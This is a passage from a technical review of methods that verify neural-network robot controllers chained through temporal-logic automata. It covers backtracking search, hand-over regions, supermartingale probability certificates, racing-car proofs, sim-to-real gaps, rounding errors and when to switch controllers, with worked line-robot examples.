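The search also never uses a controller just to move the robot into a better position. For example, the controller for A fails the test when the line robot starts anywhere in [0, 2.5]. If we add a region C = [−2, 0] with the controller u = 0.5(−1 − x), two steps with this controller take the robot to [−0.75, −0.125]. From there the controller for A gives [1.625, 1.9375], [2.8125, 2.96875] and [3.40625, 3.484375], and the test passes. The detour brings the robot's possible positions close enough together that they all reach A at the same step. The automaton remains in q₀ throughout the detour, so the search never considers it. A program could include such detours, but there is no upper limit on how long one might need to last. Wang and colleagues suggest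 that formulas with time bounds might make the problem manageable.

Finally, the search keeps the first controller that passes for each transition. For example, a drone might have to collect a parcel from depot 1 or depot 2 and then deliver it. Reaching either depot triggers the same transition, so if the controller for depot 1 passes, the program never tests a controller for depot 2. If delivery from depot 1 then fails, the program backtracks, but it has already marked the automaton state that follows the pickup as visited, so it reports no plan even if delivery from depot 2 would have worked.

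As a result, the search can fail on a set of starting states but succeed on a larger set that contains it. The larger set could make the controller for depot 1 fail its test, and the program would then try depot 2 and find a successful plan. Treating each controller as a separate branch fixes this, but with three controllers per transition and five transitions, a single path through the automaton has 243 combinations.

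Wang and colleagues state that the method is complete if three conditions hold:

- no automaton state has a self-loop, or no waiting set contains a region that has a controller
- each transition has exactly one controller
- the reachable sets are exact

The first condition is hard to meet. Their running example, ◇ℓ2 ∧ (¬ℓ2 U ℓ1), breaks it, although they say the example meets the condition. The drone is allowed to stay in ℓ1 after visiting it, so the waiting set of the second state contains ℓ1, which has a controller. Most missions that visit several regions break the condition in the same way.

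The three conditions together are not sufficient for the problem as Wang and colleagues define it. Suppose the line robot must reach A before entering B, and its library has one controller for each region. Before the robot reaches A, the waiting set contains neither region, so all three can hold. If the controller for A is the slow one, u = 0.1(4 − x), running it for 14 steps solves the task from [0, 1], but the test rejects it because the runs arrive at different steps.

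The search can also miss a valid plan because of how it assigns controllers. Suppose the controller for A never moves the robot, but the first step of the controller for B happens to end in A. A valid plan exists, but the search doesn't find it because it assigns the controller for B only to transitions that end in B. The three conditions therefore guarantee completeness only for plans that use the assigned controllers and in which every run makes each transition at the same step.

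### What "no plan found" means

A negative result means that every path the program tried contained a transition that failed the test. This result depends on the library, the starting set, the maximum horizon, the tool's settings and the order in which the program tried the controllers. In one place the 2023 paper says this output means that no suitable strategy exists. That claim is too strong and contradicts the paper's own remarks on completeness.

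A computed set can sometimes prove that the controller is at fault, as one did in the third drone mission. The program should save the set at which each test failed, because the designer will need it to decide whether to retrain a network or compute tighter sets.

Splitting the starting set may also help. For the line robot starting in [0, 2.5], cutting the interval at 2 gives two pieces that both pass, and in both cases the controller for B then finishes the task in three steps. The robot now has two plans instead of one, so it has to measure its starting position precisely enough to know which to use.

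### Later methods

Several methods from 2024 to 2026 still connect short control tasks through an automaton or a map, but they check the tasks differently or use different controllers.

*Control Synthesis for Multiple Reach-Avoid Tasks via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* works backwards from the end of a chosen path. It computes all states from which the system can complete the last task despite disturbances, then shrinks the preceding task's target to the part that lies in this set, and repeats the process back to the start. Reaching a region therefore counts as success only if the robot can complete the remaining tasks from where it arrives. In the parcel example, this would exclude every arrival from which delivery is impossible. The paper proves that the final set contains exactly the states from which the system can follow the chosen path in the available time.

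This method removes several sources of incompleteness. It considers every allowed input instead of a fixed library, and it switches tasks when the system arrives, so different runs can arrive at different times. It still has to choose a path through the automaton, but trying every path makes the method complete if the only cycles are self-loops. The paper's examples needed only a few seconds of advance computation on one graphics card. During operation, the method chooses the input every 0.1 seconds by solving a small optimisation problem, which took 0.009 seconds on average in the first example. However, the method needs the equations of motion, and its grid-based computation works only for systems with fewer than six state variables, which rules out the 2022 drone because it has six.

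Endless missions such as patrols need a different kind of automaton. In *Spatiotemporal Tubes based Controller Synthesis against Omega-Regular Specifications for Unknown Systems*, Bayezeed, Das and Jagtap (2025) use a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite run if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. A depth-first search finds a path to an accepting state and a loop from that state back to itself. They cut the path and loop into overlapping groups of three automaton states. In each group, the first transition determines where the robot starts, the second determines its target, and the middle state's self-loop determines where else it may go.

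For each task, Bayezeed and colleagues construct a tube, a range of allowed positions that changes over time. The tube begins inside the starting region, avoids the forbidden regions and ends inside the target. An explicit formula then gives inputs that keep the robot in the tube, so the method doesn't require training a network or computing reachable sets. The formula works without a model of the dynamics, but the system must have as many inputs as outputs, and the designer must know in which direction the inputs act. They demonstrated the method on a wheeled robot that can move in any direction and on a two-joint arm.

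Their tasks depend on three consecutive automaton states instead of the whole path. For eight regions in any order, there are 3,584 such groups of three states, compared with 109,600 checks in the tree. But a task can be reused on different paths only if the tube starts wide enough to contain every position where the robot might arrive.

*Patching Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions for Temporal Logic Specifications with Bounded Controls* also handles missions that never end. It starts from a single sequence of labels, with a finite beginning followed by a part that repeats forever. Each pair of consecutive labels becomes a reach-avoid task with its own winning set, the states from which the controller can complete the task. Because part of the sequence repeats, finitely many controllers are enough, and a counter records which task is active.

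*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) trains a controller for each room of a building by reinforcement learning and estimates its probability of success, with a statistical bound on the error. A planner then uses these probabilities and a map of the rooms to choose which controller to run in each room. A plan can therefore include a controller that sometimes fails, whereas the search by Wang and colleagues would reject a controller that failed from even one state in the entry set.

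## Fixing the hand-over regions first and proving probability bounds

In the search by Wang and colleagues, each check starts from the set that the previous controller produced, so its result applies only to that path. A designer can avoid this by first choosing the hand-over regions, which are sets of states where one controller stops and the next takes over. Each controller must then bring the robot from every state in one region into the next region, whichever path the robot took to reach the first.

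For the line robot, suppose the designer chooses [3, 4.75], which lies inside A, and [8.25, 9], which lies inside B. Two checks cover the task:

| From | To | Controller | Reachable sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| start, [0, 1] | [3, 4.75] | A | [2, 2.5], [3, 3.25] |
| [3, 4.75] | [8.25, 9] | B | [6, 6.875], [7.5, 7.9375], [8.25, 8.46875] |

Neither check depends on the other's result, so a program can run both at the same time. The second check stays valid if the designer later changes the starting positions or retrains the controller for A.

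Fixing the hand-over regions reduces the number of checks more for larger missions. For a mission that visits eight places in any order, the search tree contained 109,600 possible checks. With one hand-over region in each place, there are 8 legs from the start and 56 between places, so 64 checks are enough, provided that every leg avoids all the other places. At the ground robot's average of 33 seconds per check, these would take 35 minutes, compared with 42 days for all the checks in the tree.

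The hard part is choosing the regions. Using all of A, [3, 5], would fail the second check, because the set at step 2 would be [7.5, 8], which touches B at only one point. Using [3, 3.2] would fail the first check, because the robot arrives in [3, 3.25]. A controller also has to succeed from every state in its hand-over region, including those where the robot never arrives. In the table, the arrivals fill only a seventh of the region from which the controller for B must work.

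### A racing car on any track

Ivanov and colleagues used fixed regions to verify their simulated racing car. They divide driving into five modes, one for each kind of track segment: straight, 90-degree left and right turns, and 120-degree left and right turns. Each mode has a pre-region, where the car enters the segment, and a post-region at the segment's end. The proof needs two kinds of check:

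- Within a mode, the car must get from every state in the pre-region to the post-region without hitting a wall.
- Between modes, every state in a post-region must lie in the pre-region of the next mode, once the car's position is measured from the start of the new segment.

The check between modes is easy because the regions are boxes, so a program only has to test their corners. Since any segment may follow any other, the program tests every pair of modes. The result covers every track built from the five segments.

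The car receives only 21 laser range readings, which do not directly identify the segment it is in. A separate set of small networks predicts the mode from these readings, sometimes incorrectly. For example, a sharp turn looks like a straight while its corner is beyond the laser's 5-metre range. The check within a mode therefore covers the whole controller, including the effect of wrong predictions.

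Ivanov and colleagues also automated the choice of regions. Their program proposes boxes and simulates runs from random states in them. If a run hits a wall, the program marks its starting state as forbidden. If a run ends outside the next box, the program enlarges that box to include the end point. It fails if a box would have to contain a forbidden state. Otherwise it returns the smallest boxes consistent with the simulated runs, which must then pass the formal check.

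The resulting pre-region is the same for all five modes. On a track 1.5 metres wide, the car must enter within a strip 8 centimetres wide, with its heading less than a quarter of a degree off and its speed at exactly 2.4 metres per second. The boxes used for verification were slightly larger to allow for over-approximation. Training a controller that passed took three or four attempts with different rewards.

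They split each pre-region into small pieces and checked the pieces on an 80-core machine:

| Segment | Checks | Average time per check |
|---|---|---|
| 90-degree right | 1,000 | 5.8 hours |
| 90-degree left | 1,000 | 7.1 hours |
| 120-degree right | 1,000 | 12.2 hours |
| 120-degree left | 1,000 | 11.4 hours |
| Straight, first part | 20 | 0.9 hours |
| Straight, repeating part | 1 | 2 minutes |

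These averages add up to about 36,500 hours of computation, or 19 days if each check occupied one core. The networks account for only about 5% of the time on the turns. Much of the computation comes from the laser, because when a ray might hit either of two walls, the program has to follow both cases. Some checks split into more than 70 branches and took over 60 hours. For a version whose controller receives the car's exact state, 79 checks took about four hours in total.

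Accounting for the controller's timing also took much more computation. The controller runs ten times a second, so it may notice a new segment up to 0.1 seconds late, by which time the car has travelled 24 centimetres. When Ivanov and colleagues ignored this delay, each turn needed 20 checks of two to three hours instead of 1,000 longer ones.

Straight segments can have any length, so no fixed number of steps covers them all. The proof therefore uses a set of lateral positions, headings and speeds to which the car keeps returning. One group of checks shows that the car reaches this set, and the last check shows that from anywhere in the set, the car returns to it further along the track. By induction, the car reaches the end of any straight above a minimum length.

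### SpectRL and its task graph

The car's model has no random disturbance, so its proof either covers every run or fails. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, combine fixed regions with random disturbances and prove a lower bound on the probability of success. Their method, CLAPS, applies to systems of the form

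x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), ω(t))

where ω(t) is drawn independently at each step from a known distribution. The dynamics may be nonlinear, but the set of possible states must be closed and bounded.

CLAPS takes its tasks from SpectRL, a specification language that Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani introduced in 2019. A SpectRL task has a simple grammar, and each form has a direct effect on a graph of reach-avoid tasks:

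| Form | Meaning | Effect on the graph |
|---|---|---|
| achieve b | reach a state where b holds | one edge, from the start to the states where b holds |
| φ ensuring b | complete φ and keep b true throughout | limits every edge of φ's graph to states where b holds |
| φ₁ ; φ₂ | complete φ₁, then φ₂ | joins the end of the first graph to the start of the second |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | complete at least one of them | adds a branch for each |

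The line robot's task becomes

(achieve A ensuring ¬B) ; achieve B

and its graph is start → A → B. The first edge requires the robot to stay out of B, and the second has no restriction. The vertices are the hand-over regions, so the task itself determines where they are, although a designer can make them smaller. Jothimurugan's group uses the same graph in DiRL, a reinforcement-learning method that gives no formal guarantee.

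The graph has no cycles, and its size grows in proportion to the length of the specification. However, SpectRL has no "and" for combining tasks. If a robot may visit A and B in either order, the designer has to write out both orders and join them with "or". With eight regions, there would be 40,320 orders to write out. SpectRL therefore suits missions with a fixed order or a few alternatives.

### A certificate for one edge

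For each edge, CLAPS trains a controller together with a second network, V, which assigns a number to every state. A low value means the robot is close to finishing the leg, and a high value means it is in danger. If V satisfies five conditions, Žikelić and colleagues call it a multiplicative reach-avoid supermartingale, because its value falls on average along a run.

An example helps to show what the conditions do. Suppose the line robot uses the controller for A, but at each step there is a 10% chance that it slips and moves four times as far as intended. A slip takes it from x to 8 − x, so a robot at 0 could land at 8, on the edge of B. Let

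V(x) = (4 − x)/4 for x ≤ 4, and V(x) = 5(x − 4)/4 for x > 4

with the constants γ = 0.95, δ = 0.25 and λ = 5. The robot never leaves [0, 8], so only these positions matter.

| Condition | Purpose | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| V ≥ 0 everywhere | stops very negative values from hiding dangerous ones in an average | the lowest value is 0, at x = 4 |
| V ≥ δ > 0 outside the target | stops V from shrinking forever without the robot arriving | V is at least 0.25 outside A |
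| V ≤ 1 on the starting set | fixes the scale | V is 1 at x = 0 and 0.75 at x = 1 |
| V ≥ λ > 1 on the unsafe set | makes every failure a large rise in V | V is 5 at x = 8 |
| the expected next V is at most γV, outside the target and wherever V ≤ λ | makes V fall on average | 0.95V to the left of A, 0.47V to the right |

The last row is simple to check. To the left of A, a normal step halves V and a slip multiplies it by 5, so the expected value after one step is 0.9 · 0.5V + 0.1 · 5V = 0.95V. To the right of A, a slip takes the robot back to the left side, where V is a fifth as large.

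### Why the certificate gives a probability

The proof considers each run up to the point when the robot reaches the target or V reaches λ, whichever comes first. Outside the target, V falls by at least (1 − γ)δ per step on average, and it cannot go below zero, so a run eventually stops with probability one. V starts at 1 or less and does not rise on average, so its average at the stopping time is at most 1. If a fraction q of runs stop because V has reached λ, that average is at least qλ. So q is at most 1/λ, and the robot reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ.

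In the example the bound is 80%. The true probability from the worst starting point, 0, is 90%, because only a slip on the first step can take the robot into B. From any other starting point it always succeeds.

Žikelić and colleagues improve the bound by using the fact that V needs time to climb. If the robot moves at most Δ per step and V has the Lipschitz constant L, V can rise by at most LΔ per step. It therefore takes at least

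N = ⌊(λ − 1)/(LΔ)⌋

steps to get from 1 to λ. Now consider V(x(t))/γᵗ instead of V. This quantity doesn't rise on average either, because V shrinks by the factor γ in expectation while the division by γᵗ compensates. If V reaches λ at step N or later, the new quantity is at least λ/γᴺ at that moment. The same argument about averages then gives

P(the robot reaches the target safely) ≥ 1 − γᴺ/λ

The published proof has a gap here. It freezes the new quantity one step before V reaches λ, so the frozen value does not reflect that V reached λ. Freezing it when V reaches λ, as above, closes the gap and gives the same bound.

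In the slip example, one step can carry the robot from 0 to 8, so N is 0 and the improvement has no effect. It helps systems that move in small steps. With the values Žikelić and colleagues use for comparison (γ = 0.99, Δ = 0.1 and L = 5), a bound of 99.9% requires λ = 111 instead of 1,000. This makes V easier to learn because it doesn't have to rise as steeply between the starting set and the walls.

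The gain in practice is smaller than this comparison suggests. CLAPS calculates γ as 1 − δ/λ, where δ is the smallest expected drop in V that its checks establish. V is at most 1 on the starting set and cannot fall below zero, so δ is at most 1, and γ approaches 1 as λ grows. For the step size and Lipschitz constant above, γᴺ cannot fall below e⁻², or about 0.135, so the improved method lowers the bound on the failure probability by a factor of at most about 7. The published comparison also lists λ = 1,000 with γ = 0.99, which would need δ = 10, above the limit of 1. Testing the multiplicative condition directly might establish a smaller γ and give a larger gain.

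### Training and checking in a loop

CLAPS first trains the controller with PPO. A learner then adjusts the controller and V together, with a penalty for every sampled state where a condition fails. The last layer of V can only produce positive numbers, so the first condition always holds. Another penalty keeps the Lipschitz constants of both networks small.

A verifier then has to prove the conditions for all states. For the starting and unsafe sets, it cuts the state space into cells and uses interval arithmetic to bound V on each one. For the expected decrease, it tests the points of a grid and requires a safety margin:

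expected next V < V − τK, with K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1)

τ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of V, the dynamics and the controller. Between a grid point and a state near it, V changes by at most τL_V and the expected next V by at most τL_V · L_f · (L_π + 1). The margin is the sum of these two bounds, so passing the test at every grid point proves that V also decreases everywhere between them. If the test fails at a grid point, the verifier adds that point to the learner's training data and the loop repeats.

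The grid limits the method to systems with few state variables. With 300 points per axis, two variables need 90,000 points and six need more than 700 trillion. Small Lipschitz constants allow a coarser grid, so the learner penalises large ones.

The loop may also run forever. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of certificate with loops of this type, limited to ten rounds. On two of the four examples, the loop found no valid network for any kind of certificate, although semidefinite programming found polynomial certificates for both. On an easier example with two state variables, a multiplicative supermartingale with two layers of four neurons proved a probability bound of 60% in under seven seconds but failed at 80%. With eight neurons per layer, it proved 80% in 14 seconds. Two other kinds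 of certificate proved 80% even with the smaller network, so part of the difficulty comes from the five conditions.

Cao, Žikelić and colleagues also examine the conditions' assumption that the system never leaves the set on which V is defined. If it can leave, the expected next value of V is undefined at states near the edge. Many systems have no set that they never leave, particularly if the disturbance is unbounded. The remedy is to define V outside the set as well and require it to be at least λ there, which treats leaving the set as a failure.

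### Combining the edges

CLAPS works through the graph in an order that places every vertex after its predecessors. For each vertex, it keeps the best proven probability of getting there:

1. Give the start a probability of 1.
2. At the next vertex, look at each incoming edge whose source has a probability of at least p, the level required for the whole mission.
3. Use binary search to find the highest bound for which the loop can produce a controller and a valid V for that edge.
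4. Multiply the edge's bound by the probability of its source, and keep the largest product.
5. When every vertex is done, return the controllers along the best path if the final vertex has a probability of at least p.

The bounds along a path can be multiplied because each edge's bound holds from every state in its starting region, whatever happened earlier. The rule in step 2 saves work because the product never rises along a path, so no successful path can include a vertex whose product is below p.

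An edge's probability bound doesn't depend on the path before it, so CLAPS can find the path with the highest product of bounds in one pass, without backtracking. The robot switches controllers when it arrives in a region rather than after a fixed number of steps, so CLAPS can handle runs that arrive at different times, which cause the test of Wang and colleagues to fail.

### The Stochastic Nine Rooms experiment

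Žikelić and colleagues tested CLAPS on a simulated robot that moves through nine rooms in a three-by-three grid, separated by walls with openings. The state is the robot's position in a square with sides of length 3, and random noise disturbs every step. The robot starts in a small square at the centre of one corner room and has to reach the centre of the opposite corner room without touching a wall.

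They first trained a single controller for the whole route. It occasionally hit a wall, and the verification loop could not prove any bound for it. They then placed a hand-over region with sides of 0.2 at the centre of each room and gave each leg between rooms a limit of four hours. The loop produced a certificate for nine legs. In the table, (0, 0) is the starting room and (2, 2) is the final one.

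| Leg, from strongest to weakest | Proven bound |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) → (1, 0) | 75.1% |
| (2, 1) → (2, 2) | 74.5% |
| (1, 1) → (1, 2) | 73.3% |
| (0, 0) → (0, 1) | 72.3% |
| (0, 1) → (1, 1) | 72.2% |
| (1, 0) → (2, 0) | 71.4% |
| (1, 2) → (2, 1) | 68.5% |
| (0, 1) → (2, 1) | 61.5% |
| (0, 0) → (2, 0) | 57.7% |

The verified plan has three legs, and the only route of that length in the table is (0, 0) → (0, 1) → (2, 1) → (2, 2). Its bound is

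0.723 · 0.615 · 0.745 ≈ 0.331

which the paper gives as 33.0%. A longer route through (1, 1) and (1, 2) also reaches the goal, but its five bounds multiply to only 19.5%. The route through the corner room (2, 0), which looks simplest on the map, has no certificate for the leg out of that room. A designer who had divided the task by hand might have chosen it and found no proof.

A guarantee of 33% allows the robot to fail two times out of three, which is far too often for any use where a collision matters. The robot probably does much better, since none of the plotted runs with the three controllers touched a wall. The bound is low because each leg has a low certified probability and the total is the product of these probabilities. For three equal legs, a total of 90% would require about 96.5% per leg. At 75% per leg, the bound for a ten-leg mission would be below 6%.

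The 33% is a proven lower bound on the robot's probability of success under the assumed noise, whereas the 98.69% for the ground robot is the confidence in an analysis based on samples.

Žikelić and colleagues acknowledge that CLAPS may return no controller and that its bounds may be loose. But the experiment shows that dividing a task can make it possible to prove a bound where none could be proved for the whole task. Other certificates might raise that bound, since Cao and colleagues used them to prove higher bounds with networks of the same size.

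### Tasks that never end

None of these plans can handle a patrol, such as "visit A and B again and again":

□◇A ∧ □◇B

No finite run satisfies this formula, because the robot might stop patrolling after any number of visits, so the plan must be a cycle that the robot can repeat forever. The proof must show that each round ends in a state from which the next round will work.

Passing reachable sets forward can fail to show this, even when the sets are exact. After its first visit to A, the line robot is in [3, 3.25]. One round through B and back takes it to about [4.531, 4.535], which lies outside the first set, and the next round takes it to about 4.555. The sets keep rising towards a limit near 4.556 and never fit inside an earlier one, so the program never finds a repeatable round, although the robot patrols successfully.

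With the fixed regions from the beginning of this section, one more check is enough:

| From | To | Controller | Reachable sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| [8.25, 9] | [3, 4.75] | A | [6.125, 6.5], [5.0625, 5.25], [4.53125, 4.625] |

The robot can now get from any state in either hand-over region to the other region. By induction, it visits A and B infinitely often.

The racing car's proof has the same structure. Every post-region leads into the pre-region of every mode, so each pair of segments closes a cycle, and Ivanov and colleagues prove that the car keeps entering new segments for as long as it drives. *Patching Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions for Temporal Logic Specifications with Bounded Controls*, from June 2026, applies the idea to general sequences of labels, with controllers built from explicit functions instead of neural networks. A Lyapunov function decreases as the system approaches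 its goal, a barrier function keeps it away from forbidden states, and the method combines the two for each leg. The cycle closes if every leg, including the last, ends in a state from which the next leg can succeed.

Random disturbances make endless tasks much harder. If each round of a patrol has a proven success probability of 99%, the proven probability of completing every round falls to 37% after 100 rounds and tends to zero. Sometimes no better bound is possible, as in Cao and colleagues' example of a system with unbounded Gaussian noise that must stay in a bounded safe region. A large enough disturbance eventually pushes every run out, so the probability of staying safe forever is zero.

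*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) gives a certificate for endless tasks that can succeed with positive probability. The certificate covers all ω-regular properties, a class of properties of infinite sequences that includes every LTL formula. Earlier supermartingale certificates for this class could only prove that a property holds with probability one.

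The certificate consists of two functions defined on pairs of a system state and a state of a Büchi automaton for the property. The safety function starts below zero, must be at least zero wherever the automaton can no longer accept, and falls by at least ε on average at every step. These conditions bound the probability that it ever reaches zero. The liveness function is never negative, falls on average at every step outside the accepting states, and may rise by a limited amount at accepting ones. A run therefore either visits accepting states infinitely often or leaves the region where the safety function is negative. If the safety function's bound implies that runs stay in this region with probability at least p, the property holds with at least that probability.

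Henzinger and colleagues illustrate this with a random walk on a line. It starts between 2 and 3, moves by a random amount between −2 and 1 at each step, and gets stuck if it ever passes 100. The task is to visit the negative numbers infinitely often. The function x − 100 works as the safety function. It is at most −97 at the start, falls by 0.5 per step on average, and its change per step lies in a range of width 3. Their bound on the probability of failure is then

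exp(−8 · 0.5 · 97/3²) ≈ 2 · 10⁻¹⁹

The walk succeeds almost certainly because it drifts further from 100 as time passes, so a late failure becomes less and less likely.

A robot patrolling a closed room has no such drift. A continuous safety function on a closed and bounded set of states has a minimum, so it cannot keep falling by ε forever, and the certificate cannot prove a positive probability. Henzinger and colleagues search for their functions automatically when the dynamics and controller are polynomial. They tested the method on random walks, so it has not yet produced a proof for a neural-network controller. For a patrol with neural networks, a designer therefore still needs worst-case checks that close a cycle, which require a known upper limit on the disturbance.

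## Running the controller on a real robot: what the guarantee covers

Wang and colleagues tested a verified plan on a TurtleBot3 Waffle Pi, a small wheeled robot, in an indoor space with three obstacles. The robot had to visit target ℓ2 and then target ℓ1. They reused the networks from their simulations. Because the model represents the robot as a point, they shrank the targets and enlarged the obstacles by the robot's radius. The computed sets avoided the obstacles and fitted inside ℓ2 at step 23 and inside ℓ1 at step 43. The stated probability for one set is 0.9996, and multiplying it over all 43 steps gives 0.9996⁴³ ≈ 0.9829.

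Wang and colleagues ran the robot from 11 starting states, and it completed the task every time. That is a small sample, since a robot that fails in a fifth of its runs would still succeed 11 times in a row about 9% of the time. Some of the paths also ran slightly outside the computed sets, which they attribute to imperfect localisation and an inaccurate model. The proof no longer applies once the robot leaves the sets, so those runs succeeded because there was some margin around the sets.

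They then put oil on one wheel. On the way to ℓ2, the robot left the computed sets and hit an obstacle. The disturbance had exceeded the assumed bound, which allowed an error of at most 0.002 per step in each position coordinate and in the heading. By the printed equations, the robot travels up to 0.22 per step, so the allowance for position was about 1% of that distance. The collision doesn't contradict the figure of 0.9829, because that figure assumes the bound holds.

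### Model accuracy and the disturbance bound

A safety proof carries over from a model to a real robot if the model's reachable sets contain everything the robot can do. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) calls this property reachset conformance and says it is necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties. Nobody can compute a physical robot's reachable set, so engineers compare the model with recorded runs. These runs can disprove conformance but can't prove it, however many there are. The TurtleBot's paths disproved it for that robot's model, if the position readings were right.

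Engineers can also use recordings to choose the disturbance bound. The method in *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) searches for the smallest disturbance and measurement-error sets with which the model's reachable sets contain every measurement. For linear systems, this search is a linear program. Suppose the line robot's sensor is exact and its test steps end between 0.07 short of the predicted position and 0.03 beyond it. The smallest disturbance range that fits is then [−0.07, 0.03]. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) extends this kind of fitting to tasks where a robot touches objects, which makes its dynamics change abruptly.

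The fitted bound is reliable only if the test conditions represent those the robot will encounter. Runs with clean wheels, for example, would not have shown the effect of oil. A designer can add a margin, but a larger bound makes the check harder to pass.

When the proof relies on simple equations, a designer can measure how far they are from a detailed simulator. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, trained a neural network to bound this gap over the whole state space. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, showed why the bound also has to account for randomness. They ran a TurtleBot controller designed for a deterministic gap 1,000 times from one starting state in the Gazebo simulator, and it collided 44 times. They then bounded the difference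 between the equations' next state and the simulator's average next state. A controller designed to tolerate that difference had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

The formal guarantee has a confidence of 95.95% and covers only the average path. If half the runs hit a wall on the left and half hit a wall on the right, the average path would pass safely between them. At least one of the printed settings must be wrong, because they allow a position error of about 0.112 per step while the robot moves at most 0.01 per step. No controller can guarantee anything against a disturbance eleven times as large as the robot's own movement. The 1,000 runs without a collision are better evidence of safety, though they cover only one starting state in a simulator.

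Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, compared neural controllers with a linear controller on a real quadrotor. The neural controllers had passed a check on random simulated scenarios, which established with 99% confidence that at most 1% of scenarios would fail. (Such a claim requires 459 runs without a failure.) The linear controller had a stability proof for a linear model. In still air, it took longer than the neural controllers to complete the course. When a powerful fan blew on the quadrotor, the linear controller failed, while the neural controllers finished. The linear model left out too much, so the proof was less useful here than statistics from a nonlinear simulator.

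### Between time steps

The line robot's plan takes it from about 3 to about 6 in one step. Suppose there is an obstacle at [5.2, 5.8]. The computed sets before and after that step are [3, 3.25] and [6, 6.125]. Neither touches the obstacle, so the transition passes the test, but the robot still drives into the obstacle. Every sampled position in the log up to the collision would lie inside its computed set.

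A simple remedy is to enlarge each obstacle by half the longest distance the robot can travel in one step, because every point on its path is within that distance of a sample. Here the longest step is 3, so the obstacle becomes [3.7, 7.3]. This overlaps [6, 6.125], so the test correctly fails. For the TurtleBot, the extra margin would be about 0.11, in addition to the robot's radius.

Such margins can block narrow passages that the robot could safely use. It is more precise to prove safety for the whole interval between control decisions. *Constructive Hybrid Games* (2020) does this for a vehicle that must reach a goal without driving past it. The proof models control as a game in which one player picks the acceleration and an opponent picks how long it lasts, from T/2 to T. The vehicle is safe at every instant, even if the time between control decisions varies within that range.

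### Regions and measurements

The TurtleBot's plan switches controllers by time, so the robot doesn't use any labels while it runs, but the verification relies on a map of the regions. If an obstacle is 20 centimetres from its mapped position, the proof doesn't cover its real position. As with a collision between samples, the robot can hit something while its recorded positions stay inside the computed sets. A designer who knows how inaccurate the map may be can enlarge the obstacles and shrink the targets by that amount.

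Margins don't help with labels that depend on something other than the robot's state, such as whether someone is using a conference room. For these labels, the plan depends on a sensor or classifier, and the proof has to allow for its mistakes. Ivanov and colleagues did this when they verified the racing car together with the networks that recognise track segments.

Errors in the measured state affect the controller directly. If the line robot's sensor reads x + e, the controller for A moves it to

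0.5x + 2 − 0.5e

so a sensor error of up to 0.1 has the same effect as a disturbance of up to 0.05. More generally, the designer can use the network's Lipschitz constant to bound the change in its output, and add the resulting change in motion to the disturbance bound. This failure is hard to see in the robot's own log, which contains the same wrong readings. An independent measurement, such as a camera on the ceiling, would reveal it.

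A check based on reachable sets covers deliberate tampering as well as accidental error, provided the attacker can't shift the reading by more than the bound. The probability bounds from CLAPS don't cover tampering, because they assume each disturbance is an independent random draw, whereas an attacker can choose the worst value every time.

Training with noise makes a controller less sensitive to such errors. Curcio and colleagues trained one version of each controller with random errors of about 5% in the measurements and 1% in the motor commands. They also tested controllers on a cart that balances a pole. Starting 10 centimetres from its target, the real cart settled after 58 control steps (about 1.2 seconds) with the noise-trained network and 770 steps (about 15 seconds) with the network trained without noise. When they tried controllers from the first stage of training, the one trained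 with noise completed the task, but the one trained without noise failed to stabilise the real cart, although it had passed its statistical check in simulation.

### Rounding

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that computes with exact real numbers, but a robot's processor rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of operations. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, while subtracting first gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (*No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025) used such differences to build networks with hidden behaviour that appears only on certain hardware or software. Every verifier they tested approved networks that misbehaved when deployed.

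For networks that nobody has tampered with, the effect of rounding errors seems to be tiny. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied a verifier for image classifiers that certifies that no small change to an image alters its class. Murray found false certificates for three ordinary networks, but only for changes of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. A search found none at the sizes people normally test, from 0.141 to 0.3. Murray then added huge numbers to one layer and subtracted their effect in the next. These almost cancel in exact arithmetic but leave large rounding errors in the deployed network. For a digit classifier, 24 of the 9,549 certified images then had false certificates, while accuracy barely changed.

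A designer who trains the networks can treat rounding as a small addition to the disturbance bound, but still has to calculate it. Murray's method computes how far rounding can move the network's output and requires that much extra margin. This calculation is most important for networks from an untrusted source.

Rounding errors in the verifier can also make it accept a transition that it should reject. The line robot's set at step 2, [3, 3.25], touches the edge of A, so a program that rounds 2.9999999 up to 3 could make this mistake. Sound tools round the ends of each interval outwards. *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (2017) presents a method that accounts for both finite precision and sampling when constructing a controller.

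### When to switch controllers

The TurtleBot switches to its second controller after 23 steps, wherever it is. Another rule is to switch when the robot observes that the automaton state has changed, which for a reach-avoid task means that it has arrived. The difference matters as soon as an assumption fails. Suppose a headwind that the designer did not expect takes 0.3 off every step of the line robot, which starts at 0:

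| Step | Switching after two steps | Switching on arrival in A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 2.55, switches to B's controller | 2.55 |
| 3 | 5.48 | 2.98 |
| 4 | 6.94 | 3.19, in A, switches |
| 5 | 7.67, plan ends | 5.79 |
| 6 | | 7.10 |
| 7 | | 7.75 |
| 8 | | 8.07, in B |

With the fixed schedule, the robot jumps over A and stops short of B. If B's controller ran for one more step, the robot would enter B without having visited A, which would permanently violate the formula. If the controllers switch on arrival instead, the robot finishes three steps late.

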